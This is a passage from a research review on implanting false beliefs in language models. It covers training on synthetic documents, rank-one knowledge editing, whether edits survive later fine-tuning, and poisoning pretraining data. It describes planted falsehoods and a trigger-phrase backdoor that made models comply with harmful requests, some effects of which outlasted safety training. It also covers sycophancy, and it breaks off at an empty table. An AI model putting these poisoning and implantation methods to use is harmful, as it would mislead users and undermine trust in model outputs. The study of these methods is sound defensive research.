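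The scores also leave out responses that the judge found ambiguous. If a model became unsure about cake temperatures and avoided giving one, its answers would be excluded instead of lowering the rate of false belief. The many ambiguous answers in Churina and colleagues' experiment suggest that this can matter. Many after-cutoff claims denied surprising events that had really happened, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The untrained model already tended to assume that those events had not occurred, so a high score on such a claim is weak evidence that the documents taught the model anything.

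The false claims carried over to other languages even though the models trained only on English documents. When the researchers translated direct questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, the models gave the false answer about as often as in English. Churina and colleagues found only partial transfer to Russian. Their models were at least ten times smaller and read much shorter passages, and either difference might explain the weaker transfer.

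### Holding the claim under challenge

Prompted models used a claim well but abandoned it easily. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. Prompted models then gave the true answer much more often, while document-trained models changed little. For example, Kansas voters rejected an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, but one model had learned from documents that they approved it. After the warning, that model still reported a 52–48% win for the amendment, while a prompted copy gave the real outcome.

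When the researchers asked document-trained models what was wrong with a passage containing the false claim, the models usually missed the falsehood unless it was egregious. The Kansas model instead objected to the date an abortion ban took effect, then repeated the false claim that the amendment had passed.

Document-trained models also kept defending the claims they had learned through four-turn debates in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions. This test is easier than it sounds. In the Kansas debate that Slocum and colleagues print, Claude argues that a narrow win could not have had such immediate legal effects, but never mentions that the amendment lost. Some of its messages also break off mid-sentence. The debate shows that the model could defend its story against objections about plausibility, but not that it would keep doing so when given evidence against it.

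Evidence worked much better. When each model called an imaginary web search tool that returned a detailed account of the truth, false belief fell substantially. But when the tool returned the false account to the original model, which had not been trained on the false claim, that model adopted it about as readily for most types of claim. The true pages therefore corrected the implanted claim because models tend to adopt what a search returns, whether it is true or false.

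Longer reasoning before the answer made almost no difference to whether a model kept to an implanted claim. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. In one response about cakes, the reasoning mentioned the common advice to bake at 350°F, compared it with the implanted figure of 450°F, and ended with 450°F. Models switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. They may not have been trained to question claims they already treat as true. If so, later models with that training could behave differently.

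### What the activations show

A model might act as if a claim were true while still representing it as false. To check for this, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate true from false statements on unrelated topics, then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted an implantation as successful only when the probe labelled the false version true and the true version false. For the claim about baking cakes, it had to label 450°F true and 350°F false.

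Claims learned from documents usually passed the standard probe, except for the egregious ones. So did claims given in prompts, even though prompted models drop them under mild pressure. Passing the probe alone is therefore poor evidence that a model holds a claim deeply. The probe may partly detect what a model will assert in its current context.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and also used 20 true facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The probe caught most of the false claims, but missed all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

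A model may still believe a claim that a probe can distinguish from real knowledge. The probe partly detected how normal or surprising a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so it may have been responding to the style of the training documents. Conversely, a claim that the probe fails to flag could still differ from real knowledge in some way that a single linear classifier can't detect.

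Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a refined version of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in a model's intermediate layers as it wrote about a claim. These words appeared clearly when Qwen3-8B processed a false claim it had not learned. In copies trained on 10,000 documents about the claim, they appeared no more strongly than for true facts. This supports the idea that document training changes more than the wording of answers, at least in a small model.

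### How many documents, and what kind

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Models typically began to adopt a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Models trained on 10,000 documents gave the false answer to most direct questions about subtle and before-cutoff claims. Adoption of egregious claims continued to increase with more documents.

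These numbers are not a general threshold. Churina and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model strongly preferred false answers after only about 89 passages per fact, each at most 256 tokens long. Slocum and colleagues used larger models, mixed their documents with unrelated web pages, and trained a small added set of weights. They also tested for agreement with a detailed story, while Churina and colleagues' models had to produce only a word or a number. Any of these differences could raise the number of documents needed.

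The number of training steps also matters. A run on 2,000 documents has a twentieth as many steps as a run on 40,000, so the experiment on document counts varied both. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of documents to keep the number of steps constant, the model learned the more plausible claims about as well as it had from 40,000 different documents. For one less plausible claim, the rate of false answers to open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated ones.

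The variety of the training texts had its largest effect on how widely a model used a claim. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 texts but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least varied set, every text paraphrased the same description. Models trained on that set answered direct questions about as well as the others but did much worse at applying the claim in indirect tasks.

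Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model needs to see a fact worded in different ways to answer questions about it. A model that reads 40,000 rewordings of "cakes bake at 450°F" can repeat the temperature however someone asks for it. But to use the temperature in an oven program or a maintenance budget, the model also seems to need texts that apply the claim in different settings, such as a recipe, an equipment review and a safety manual.

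To find out which other features mattered, the researchers began with poor documents that contradicted the story in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude fix one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story and stating the claim more clearly both helped a great deal, while making the documents more realistic helped much less. Before this training, the Llama model rated many of the finished documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers. This fits the earlier finding that a disclaimer at the top of each document weakened only egregious claims.

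The models adopted the claims about equally whether the documents credited them to well-known real people and organisations, credited them to invented ones, or had all signs of authority removed. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models could learn to trust a reliable source, which seems to conflict with this. But in their training text, only one source agreed with other documents, so the model had a reason to tell sources apart. In the synthetic documents, a famous university and an unknown blogger would both have recommended 450°F, so the model had nothing to gain from learning which to trust. The result from the synthetic documents shows that a famous name adds little to a claim that every document supports,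 but not what happens when a trusted source and an untrusted one disagree.

### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Plausibility limited how deeply the model believed a claim more than any feature of the documents did. The model that learned the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a passage stating the law, it identified the law as false. In another test, models read full accounts of the true and false versions side by side and chose between them, and neither documents nor prompting produced much belief in the egregious claims. The strict probe also classified those claims as false.

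The model's answers before training partly predicted how well training would instill each false belief. The researchers gave the original model multiple-choice questions with the true and false versions of a claim as options, and averaged the log-probability it assigned to the false version. Across the 24 claims, this average predicted the rate of false belief after training with an r² near 0.6 on most measures, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted much less.

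That correlation uses the level of belief after training, not the change in belief. If a model already partly believes a claim, the claim will probably score high afterwards even if training does little. Subtracting each claim's starting score would show how much of the result comes from training.

The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict with Churina and colleagues, who report that concrete, well-known facts shifted most. Suppose each question has only two possible answers. Before training, a model gives the false answer "78" a probability of 1% as gold's atomic number, and gives a false rumour about a golfer 40%. After training, the probabilities are 60% and 90%. The model has shifted further on the well-known fact, by 59 percentage points against 50, and its log-likelihood preference for the true answer has also dropped further, by 5.0 against 2.6. But it still gives the rumour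 a higher probability than "78", so both reports could be right about the same model.

Other differences support the same conclusion. Churina and colleagues' facts came mostly from school subjects and general knowledge, so even the less familiar ones were unlike an obscure news event. A model also has to be able to state a fact before it can visibly lose it, and their smallest models gave malformed answers to some questions before any training on false claims. Concrete facts tend to have one-word answers, which are easy to learn and to score.

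Their tests also consisted mostly of direct questions, so a model that gave the inverse cube law as its answer but rejected it on reflection would have counted as poisoned. The two studies suggest that repetition can change a model's answer to a question about almost any fact, but that the model is less likely to stand by a claim under scrutiny if it conflicts with much of what the model has learned. This explanation is untested, because nobody has applied both sets of measures to the same facts and models.

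Model size doesn't obviously explain the conflict. When Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models adopted the claims as strongly as smaller ones or more so, despite their greater knowledge.

### Damage beyond the claim

Training on thousands of documents about one subject can make a model bring it up where it doesn't belong. One set of documents made false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on them without precautions could mention the drug when someone asked for career advice in healthcare policy.

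Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a similar bias inside models. They could identify the subject of the fine-tuning by applying simple tools to the change in a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues found traces of the fine-tuning even when the model was processing unrelated web pages.

To reduce this problem, their final recipe included ordinary web pages and a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. The model read the marker but did not have to predict it, so it could learn to raise the subject after the marker and not elsewhere. Together these greatly reduced stray mentions without weakening the belief much, though the models still raised the subject somewhat more often than before training.

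A more worrying side effect is damage to a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Nutter and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this, which Sutradhar and Roger used on their own models. It gives a model a name and the text "Is it real or fictional? It is", with the name in place of the first "it", and measures how likely the model is to continue with "real". The score is

mean p(real) for 24 real things − mean p(real) for 24 fictional things.

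A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The fictional names include famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and newly invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite. The test averages over three wordings and three sets of instructions.

Sutradhar and Roger report that models trained on documents about a single false claim lose this ability to tell real things from invented ones. The models' scores on general tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within the noise. However, a model's score for telling real from invented can fall for different reasons. A model that gives real things 0.95 and invented things 0.05 scores 0.90, the difference between the two. Its score would drop to 0.15 if it became credulous and gave invented things 0.80, or if it began to doubt what it knows and gave real things 0.20.

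The cause is also uncertain. Sutradhar and Roger had trained another model on documents about roughly a thousand claims, with each document's claim stated in a prompt tag, so that the model would accept whatever the tag contained. This model kept most of its ability to tell real from fictional, but its training data also included ordinary chatbot answers and documents about true facts. If the single-claim models trained only on false documents, as the description suggests, the damage could come from either the missing tag or the missing true documents and chatbot answers. Slocum and colleagues mixed web pages into their training data, so running the same test on their models would help separate these explanations.

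### Laboratory documents and the open web

In these experiments, every document about a claim supports it. On the web, documents about a claim rarely all agree. Most recipes for a plain cake use an oven at around 350°F, so a model trained on 40,000 web pages recommending 450°F would also be trained on many recipes that contradict them.

Laboratory documents also have the advantage of coming later in training. Models are trained on them in small batches after pretraining, with no later text to overwrite them, whereas a web page may appear long before training ends.

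The features of the synthetic documents that helped most are ones web pages tend to lack. Claude revised the documents to remove contradictions and vague statements, and all of them drew on one story with the same names, dates and explanations. People who repeat a rumour online often get details wrong, mention it only in passing, or dispute it.

On the other hand, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an essay about using machine-written texts to shape a model's character, argues that models should be able to recognise such texts as fabricated because nothing else in the corpus refers to them. Models might then learn from them differently than from real documents. In fine-tuning, the results on realism and disclaimers count against this, since models adopted claims from documents they could identify as synthetic. The argument could still hold for pretraining, where models have more to compare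 because real and fabricated accounts of the same subject appear side by side.

The experiments therefore most resemble the open web when a subject has few independent sources and the false claim is believable. A false story about a little-known company or a recent local vote could meet both conditions. If one organisation published the story as many different but consistent articles, and no one else had written about the event before the developer collected the training text, that text would contain little to contradict it. Millions of recipes, by contrast, would contradict a false baking temperature.

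## Whether a changed belief survives later training

A model's weights usually keep changing after it has learned a claim. The developer fine-tunes it into a chatbot, companies adapt it to their own tasks, and later updates train it on newer text. This training can alter weights that the claim depends on, even when none of the new text mentions the claim.

Researchers have studied the persistence of changed beliefs most closely through knowledge editing, which replaces one fact by directly changing a small set of weights. They know exactly what changed and when, so they can easily measure later decay. But editing changes the weights very differently from training a model on a claim thousands of times. How relevant this decay is to belief drift depends on how edits work.

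### How a layer can store a fact

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes the hidden state of one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies again by a second matrix, W. If k is the list of numbers that goes into W and v is the list that comes out, then

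v = Wk.

The layer adds v to the token's hidden state. We can think of W as a store of facts, in which the key k identifies a subject and the value v holds what the layer has learned about it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found support for this reading in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to stop predicting the right answer, and then restored the model's original hidden states one at a time. Some of the states that did most to restore the answer "Seattle" were in the middle layers at the last token of the name, and their effect depended mainly on the feed-forward parts of the model.

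### Rewriting one fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) can make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. It first runs the name through the model after many short random openings and averages the keys, the vectors that represent the name at the layer being edited, to get k*. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the layer's normal output. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" about the same, so the model should still describe the Space Needle as a tower.

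The weights change only in the last step, when ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Here C = KKᵀ, where K is a matrix of keys taken from Wikipedia text, so C measures how strongly each direction appears in ordinary text. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and v* − Wk* is the gap between the new value and the current one. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals v*. The added term is a column times a row, which is called a rank-one matrix.

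Any other subject, with key k, receives the fraction (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* of the same change. Suppose keys had only two numbers and C were the identity matrix, and so dropped out of the formula. If the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), the edit has no effect on a subject with key (0, 1). A subject with key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change, so the model might become more likely to place it in Paris too. Real keys have thousands of numbers, and C⁻¹ weakens the edit along directions that are common in the keys of ordinary text.

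To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of false statements paired with the true ones. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. The true answer remained more probable for 75.4% of similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, down from 78.1% before the edit. The edit works in only one direction, so changing the city that follows "The Space Needle is in" does not change which landmark the model names for Seattle.

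GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer in 22.2% of cases before any edit, so an edited model whose rate falls back to about 22% has probably lost the edits altogether.

### Editing many facts

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. They put the new keys into a matrix K₁ and the gaps between the wanted and current values into a matrix R, and add

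Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to the weights, where C₀ is a weighted version of C that stands for what the layer already stores. ROME forces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT looks for the smallest total error, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J.

After 10,000 edits, GPT-J scored 96.7% on the edited questions, up from 26.4%. The questions came from zsRE, a dataset about real-world facts, so the model could presumably answer some of them correctly before the edits.

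Later edits can damage earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited facts in GPT-J one at a time and found that the model forgot some of the earlier edits. It forgot a little over a third as many when edited with the MEMIT method as when edited with ROME.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent such damage by confining each change to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀, computes a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, and adds ΔP instead of Δ. Because ΔPK₀ is zero, the old keys still produce their old values. In the two-number example, if every existing key were a multiple of (0, 1), AlphaEdit could change only how the layer responds to the first number. Few directions are completely unused in a real model, so the method also allows changes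 in directions that existing keys barely use.

The restriction helps when edits accumulate. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% worked with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether edits to a model survive fine-tuning for another task. Their 254 configurations combined several models, up to 10,000 edits, and three editing methods: MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, which trains a small network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into an edit. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, with a variant called DoRA, or by updating all the weights. Most of the fine-tuning used commonsense questions unrelated to the edits.

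Success rates for 1,000 zsRE edits show how much the outcome varied:

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 98.98% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 10.22% |
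| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

On average, full fine-tuning removed more edits than LoRA or DoRA, as Cheng and colleagues conclude, but in GPT-J it removed almost none of these edits and LoRA removed more. They describe the drop from 93.23% to 50.45% as the largest, but full fine-tuning lowered the same edited model's score to 24.36%. The largest drop on zsRE was in GPT-2 XL with 100 AlphaEdit edits, from 97.18% to 18.04%.

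Scores in the low twenties probably mean that no edits survived, because unedited models score about 22% (GPT-2 XL), 26% (GPT-J) and 37% (Llama 3 8B) on zsRE in the papers that introduced the editing methods. Llama 2's 10.22% is lower than any of these, so fine-tuning probably also made the model worse at answering such questions, or changed the form of its answers. A score can therefore fall for reasons other than lost edits.

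The scoring method matters for the same reason. On zsRE the model must produce the new answer, whereas on CounterFact it must only give the new answer a higher probability than the old one. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the zsRE score by 30.1 percentage points and the CounterFact score by only 4.8. This gap would be expected if fine-tuning had weakened the model's preference for many of the new answers without reversing it, although the different facts in the two datasets may also contribute.

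In every model, MEND edits lost between 17 and 19 points on zsRE after fine-tuning with DoRA. MEND's CounterFact edits had nearly all failed before fine-tuning, so their scores had little room to fall. The content of the later training also seems to matter. In five of six comparisons, edited models scored lower after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, than after fine-tuning on the commonsense questions.

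Some edits barely decayed, but not all of these results are convincing. In both GPT-J and Llama 2, the score for 100 AlphaEdit edits is identical to two decimal places before and after DoRA fine-tuning, although LoRA, a very similar method, lowered the scores by 15 and 35 points. An error in copying the figures seems more likely than no decay at all.

The paper's abstract reports that 25.27% of successful AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J became unsuccessful. This figure is also hard to interpret, because the success rate in that configuration fell from 89.81% to 49.97%. If both figures counted whole edits, at least 44% of the successful edits must have failed. The zsRE success rates apparently give partial credit, since a count of 100 edits can't produce a score such as 88.79%. For CounterFact, the paper attributes similar mismatches to failed edits that began to work. But in one case, 18% of successful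 edits supposedly failed while the success rate fell by only 3 points, and only 1% of the edits had failed to begin with, which is too few to make up the difference.

### Failed edits that began to work

Fine-tuning sometimes raised the success rate. For the 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning raised it from 77.85% to 81.22%, even though the fine-tuning text was unrelated to the edited facts.

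One edit was meant to make a model say that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. The edited model answered "United States", but after fine-tuning it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can interfere with one another. An edit that changes someone else's language from English to Russian might also make "English" less likely for Darrieux, and when fine-tuning removes that edit, the model starts to answer "English" for her. They did not test this by removing single edits. The case still shows that a claim can affect the weights without appearing in the answer, and that unrelated training can make it appear.

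### Why edits decay

Cheng and colleagues measured how far editing and fine-tuning each moved the models' activations. Fine-tuning moved them much further, across more layers, and in a nearly unrelated direction. The edits that survived fine-tuning had moved the activations more than those that disappeared, so small, local edits may be lost in the larger changes that fine-tuning makes.

They explain separately why AlphaEdit's edits are especially fragile. The edits change the weights in directions that existing knowledge does not use, so, they argue, fine-tuning can overwrite them without increasing the loss. But the absence of a penalty does not by itself cause the weights to change. A gradient step changes the weight matrix W along the keys that occur in the fine-tuning text, so W should stay roughly the same in directions those keys do not use.

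Fine-tuning the earlier layers also changes the key that the model computes for "Space Needle", which could weaken the edit. An AlphaEdit change responds only to the part of the key that lies in rarely used directions. That part is probably small, so a slight shift in the key could greatly alter the edit's effect. None of these studies measured this, but a researcher could test it by giving the fine-tuned layer the original key and checking whether the edited answer returns.

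### Edited facts compared with pretrained ones

If an edited fact fades during later training, that is weak evidence that edits are especially fragile unless ordinary facts survive the same training. Wen and Zhang (2025) compared the two in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They edited 50 facts that a model already recalled reliably, making each one false, and also tracked 100 other such facts that they left unedited.

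They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on ordinary web text, short factual statements, film reviews or example answers to instructions. To avoid teaching the model anything about the test facts, they removed all text containing the important words from the prompts and the true answers. They counted a fact as retained if the first meaningful word of the model's continuation was correct.

They repeated the test on Llama 3 8B with example answers only:

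| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN, like MEND, trains a second network to produce the edits. Even its edits were less stable during fine-tuning than the pretrained facts, although the two columns make them look equally durable. All the edits worked at first, so every loss in the first column occurred during fine-tuning. The pretrained facts had already fallen from 100% to about 80% after the editing, and fine-tuning hardly changed them further.

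The early fall in accuracy on the pretrained facts is odd, because one edit should not disturb a fifth of a model's unrelated knowledge. In ROME's original tests, edits did much less damage, even to closely related subjects. Part of the fall might have occurred because Wen and Zhang selected the facts by the model's most probable next token but scored them by its first meaningful word.

One edit to GPT-2 XL changed its answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The edited model gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992. This fell to 0.297 after less than half a pass of further training on the web text. After two passes, neither "Apple" nor "Microsoft" was among the three most likely answers, which were "Intel" (0.247), "Nokia" and "Google".

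The other ROME edits were similar. When the model stopped giving the false answer, it usually gave another word of the same kind instead of the truth. Cheng and colleagues saw this too. One model said the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Paris before an edit, in Philadelphia after it, and in London after fine-tuning. In another of their examples, however, the original answer returned. A study that records only whether an edit survived would count "Intel" and "Microsoft" as the same result, although only one is correct.

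The model's confidence in an answer was a poor predictor of how long the answer would survive later training. It gave newly edited answers probabilities above 99% and pretrained facts an average of only about 40% to 60%, depending on which of Wen and Zhang's figures one uses, yet the pretrained facts lasted longer. A log-likelihood preference measured straight after exposure can therefore show that a model strongly favours a claim without showing how long that preference will last.

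### Are edits too local and too narrow to last?

Wen and Zhang propose that edited facts fade because an edit sits in a few layers and comes from a single wording, whereas pretraining stores a fact across many layers from many different sentences. They tested only the part about layers. When they edited one of GPT-2 XL's first layers and then fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48, the edited facts lasted as well as the pretrained ones. In another test they fine-tuned five neighbouring layers at a time. The edited facts faded most when the five were centred on the edited layer, while the choice of layers made little difference to the pretrained facts.

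Cheng and colleagues conclude, contrary to Wen and Zhang, that sparing the edited layers from fine-tuning doesn't protect edits in Llama 2, but their comparison may use scores from another model. When they fine-tuned only the unedited layers, the success of 100 AlphaEdit edits fell from 96% to 72%. They report 98% after fine-tuning every layer, but that score and the corresponding 90.55% for 1,000 edits are identical to the GPT-2 XL scores in their main results. Their main results for Llama 2 after fine-tuning every layer are much lower, between 48% and 66% for 100 edits. By those figures, sparing the edited layers did protect the edits somewhat.

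The edits still lost about a quarter of their success when later training left the weights that stored them unchanged, so changes to those weights can't be the only cause. Changes to earlier layers can alter the key, and changes to later layers can alter how the model uses the value.

The part about wording remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require inserting the same fact from one sentence and from many differently worded ones, with the same layer and initial probability, and then applying the same fine-tuning to both. MALMEN's results suggest that narrowness alone does not explain the decay. MALMEN changed only six layers and made each edit from a single statement, but in Llama 3 more than twice as many of its edits lasted as ROME's.

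Besides being learned differently, the pretrained facts were true and fitted the other facts the model had learned, whereas every edit contradicted a fact the model had recalled with confidence. Falsity alone doesn't explain why the edits faded, because edits based on zsRE's real-world facts faded too. But a mismatch with related facts might contribute, and it would affect a falsehood learned from text just as much.

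### Falsehoods planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changed beliefs persist, using the comparisons they had planted in the pretraining text of OLMo-style models. Fifty compared products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 were factual, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The planted text favoured a randomly chosen product in each product comparison and the wrong answer in each factual one.

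Each comparison had 50 differently worded questions. The models trained on answers to 40 of them and were tested on the other ten. The researchers spread the planted text at random through pretraining rather than putting it all at the end.

The researchers then turned the models into chatbots in two stages. They trained them first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. Afterwards, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than unpoisoned ones did, for both products and facts. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the largest model answered that Texas was slightly smaller and cited two false figures for their areas.

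This is more direct evidence about drift than any edit, because the models learned the falsehoods through ordinary next-token training and from varied questions. The planted preferences persisted through chatbot training, but the share that was lost can't be calculated, because Zhang and colleagues measured the shift in these preferences only after that training and gave only examples from before it.

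The design also made persistence more likely. The planted text was all conversations between a user and an assistant, the same format as the later training and the test. Edits made with ROME lasted best when the later training text resembled the statements used for editing, so a match in format may help a claim survive. A rumour from news articles might not carry over into chat as well. The amount of false text was also large, and the models were trained on only about 5% as much text as the full OLMo models, which gave them less time to learn the truth.

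Chatbot training did overcome one planted behaviour, which was complying with harmful requests whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. After safety training, the poisoned models produced unsafe answers no more often than clean ones. This is probably because safety training used the same kind of request and taught the opposite response, whereas general examples of helpful conversation would rarely mention the height of Mont Blanc.

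Even then, the trigger often made the poisoned models write incoherent text, which clean models did not do. The models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour, but some effect of the planted text had clearly outlasted training against it. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), behaviours that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining also survived both stages of chatbot training.

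### From edits to belief drift

The decay of a surgical edit is weak evidence that a claim repeated in varied text will fade. ROME changes one matrix so that one key produces a new value, whereas training on thousands of articles about a false claim changes weights throughout the model and connects the claim to many other subjects. Slocum and colleagues found that, before any further training, models that learned a claim from documents applied it in related tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

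The pretrained facts in Wen and Zhang's study are in one respect a better comparison, because the models had learned them from repeated text. Further training hardly affected these facts. But Wen and Zhang had picked facts that the models gave with high confidence, and text on the web often supports such facts and rarely contradicts them. Many true statements would contradict a false claim about a famous building, so the claim might be less durable than those facts even if it had appeared just as often.

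Varied wording may not slow forgetting by much. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, models forgot reworded passages only slightly more slowly than exact copies. The result could differ for a claim that appears thousands of times in the training data, but varied wording alone is not enough reason to assume that a claim will last.

Researchers could test directly whether the decay of edits predicts the decay of claims learned from documents. They would put the same false claim into two copies of one model, one by editing and the other by training on documents, and adjust the amount of each until both copies preferred the claim equally. They would then fine-tune both copies in the same way on unrelated text. If only the edited copy lost the claim, the decay of edits would be a poor guide to how long claims learned from documents last. If both lost it at the same rate, the editing studies would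 be much more relevant than they now appear.

### Erasing, suppressing and outweighing a claim

When a model stops giving a false answer, one of several things may have happened. Later training could have erased the claim, leaving the model as if it had never been trained on it. It could have suppressed the answer in some situations while leaving the model likely to give it in others. Or newer text could have outweighed the claim, so that the model has learned both versions but now assigns the true one a higher probability.

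Anyone who has kept the matrix that ROME added to a model can subtract it to recover the old weights, as long as no one has trained the model since. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of such a change to identify the edited layer, and the edited weights to infer what kind of fact the edit altered. A claim learned from repeated text cannot be subtracted this way, because its effect is spread over thousands of updates that also contain what the model learned from other text.

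Suppression is easiest to see when the model's weights stay fixed. Slocum and colleagues' models often stopped repeating an implanted claim after a search tool returned correct information, but the same model would presumably repeat the claim in a new session without the search. Fine-tuning can also suppress a claim in only some formats. If all the corrections look like chatbot answers, a model can learn to give the true answer in chat but still give the false one when it continues a news article. A test that used only chat questions would then make the correction appear to have worked.

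The amount of true text needed to outweigh a false claim depends on how much true and false text the model has already seen. Suppose a model has trained on 700 false texts and 300 true ones, and gives the false answer 70% of the time. If the order of training made no difference, adding 400 true texts would make the two answers equally likely, since there would be 700 texts for each. Reducing the false answer to 10% would require adding 6,000 true texts to the original 1,000, because the 700 false texts would then be 10% of 7,000. The real number could be smaller, because later text has more influence than earlier text that the model has partly forgotten. But the correction can also fade if the developer then trains the model on unrelated text.

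The model's stated answer is not enough to distinguish these outcomes. Suppose exposure raises the probability of a false answer from 2% to 70%, and corrective training then lowers it to 10% and makes the true answer the most likely. The model appears corrected, but the false answer is still five times as probable as it was before the exposure.

A model may still retain a false claim even when it assigns that claim a low probability. An edit meant to change a model's answer about Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue had no visible effect at first, but the new answer appeared after unrelated training. A corrected claim might return in the same way if later fine-tuning weakened the correction more than the claim.

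Relearning gives a more sensitive test. A researcher corrects a model until it prefers the truth as strongly as a copy that never saw the falsehood, then trains both on the false claim. If the comparison copy needs 80 false passages before its answer changes and the corrected model needs only 20, the corrected model probably kept something from the earlier exposure. The comparison copy should first be trained on the same corrective texts, since these can repeat the false claim in order to deny it. Both models should also be trained on an unrelated falsehood, because the corrected model may have become quicker to adopt any new claim.

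## Repetition within a conversation

A user can change a chatbot's answer without changing the model's weights. Suppose the user writes "Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*" and then asks who directed the film. The model's attention heads bring information from the first sentence to the point where the answer begins, so "Hitchcock" can become more probable than the correct answer, "Kubrick".

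### Why earlier text changes an answer

Names that appear once in a document often appear again, so training on ordinary text teaches a model to raise the probability of words already in its context window. It may therefore repeat "Hitchcock" whether or not he directed the film. It may also defer to the user, because chatbot training rewards answers that people like, and people often like agreement. Researchers call the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong sycophancy.

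The model may also treat the sentence as evidence, which is often sensible because a user can know things that were not in the training text. But repeating the sentence should not strengthen that evidence. Suppose a model puts the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of Kubrick, and that a source is ten times as likely to name Hitchcock if he was the director as if he was not. After one statement from that source, the odds should fall to 9.9 to 1. The odds should stay there after a second copy of the same sentence, but a model that counted the copy as independent evidence would cut them to about even.

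Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, measured how repeating a false statement affects answers that a model already gets right. They asked four models 1,000 trivia questions, kept the ones each model answered correctly, and asked those again after one, two, five or ten copies of a false statement. As controls, they also asked the questions with nothing added and with one unrelated statement. The table gives the share of correct answers.

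| Text before the question | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
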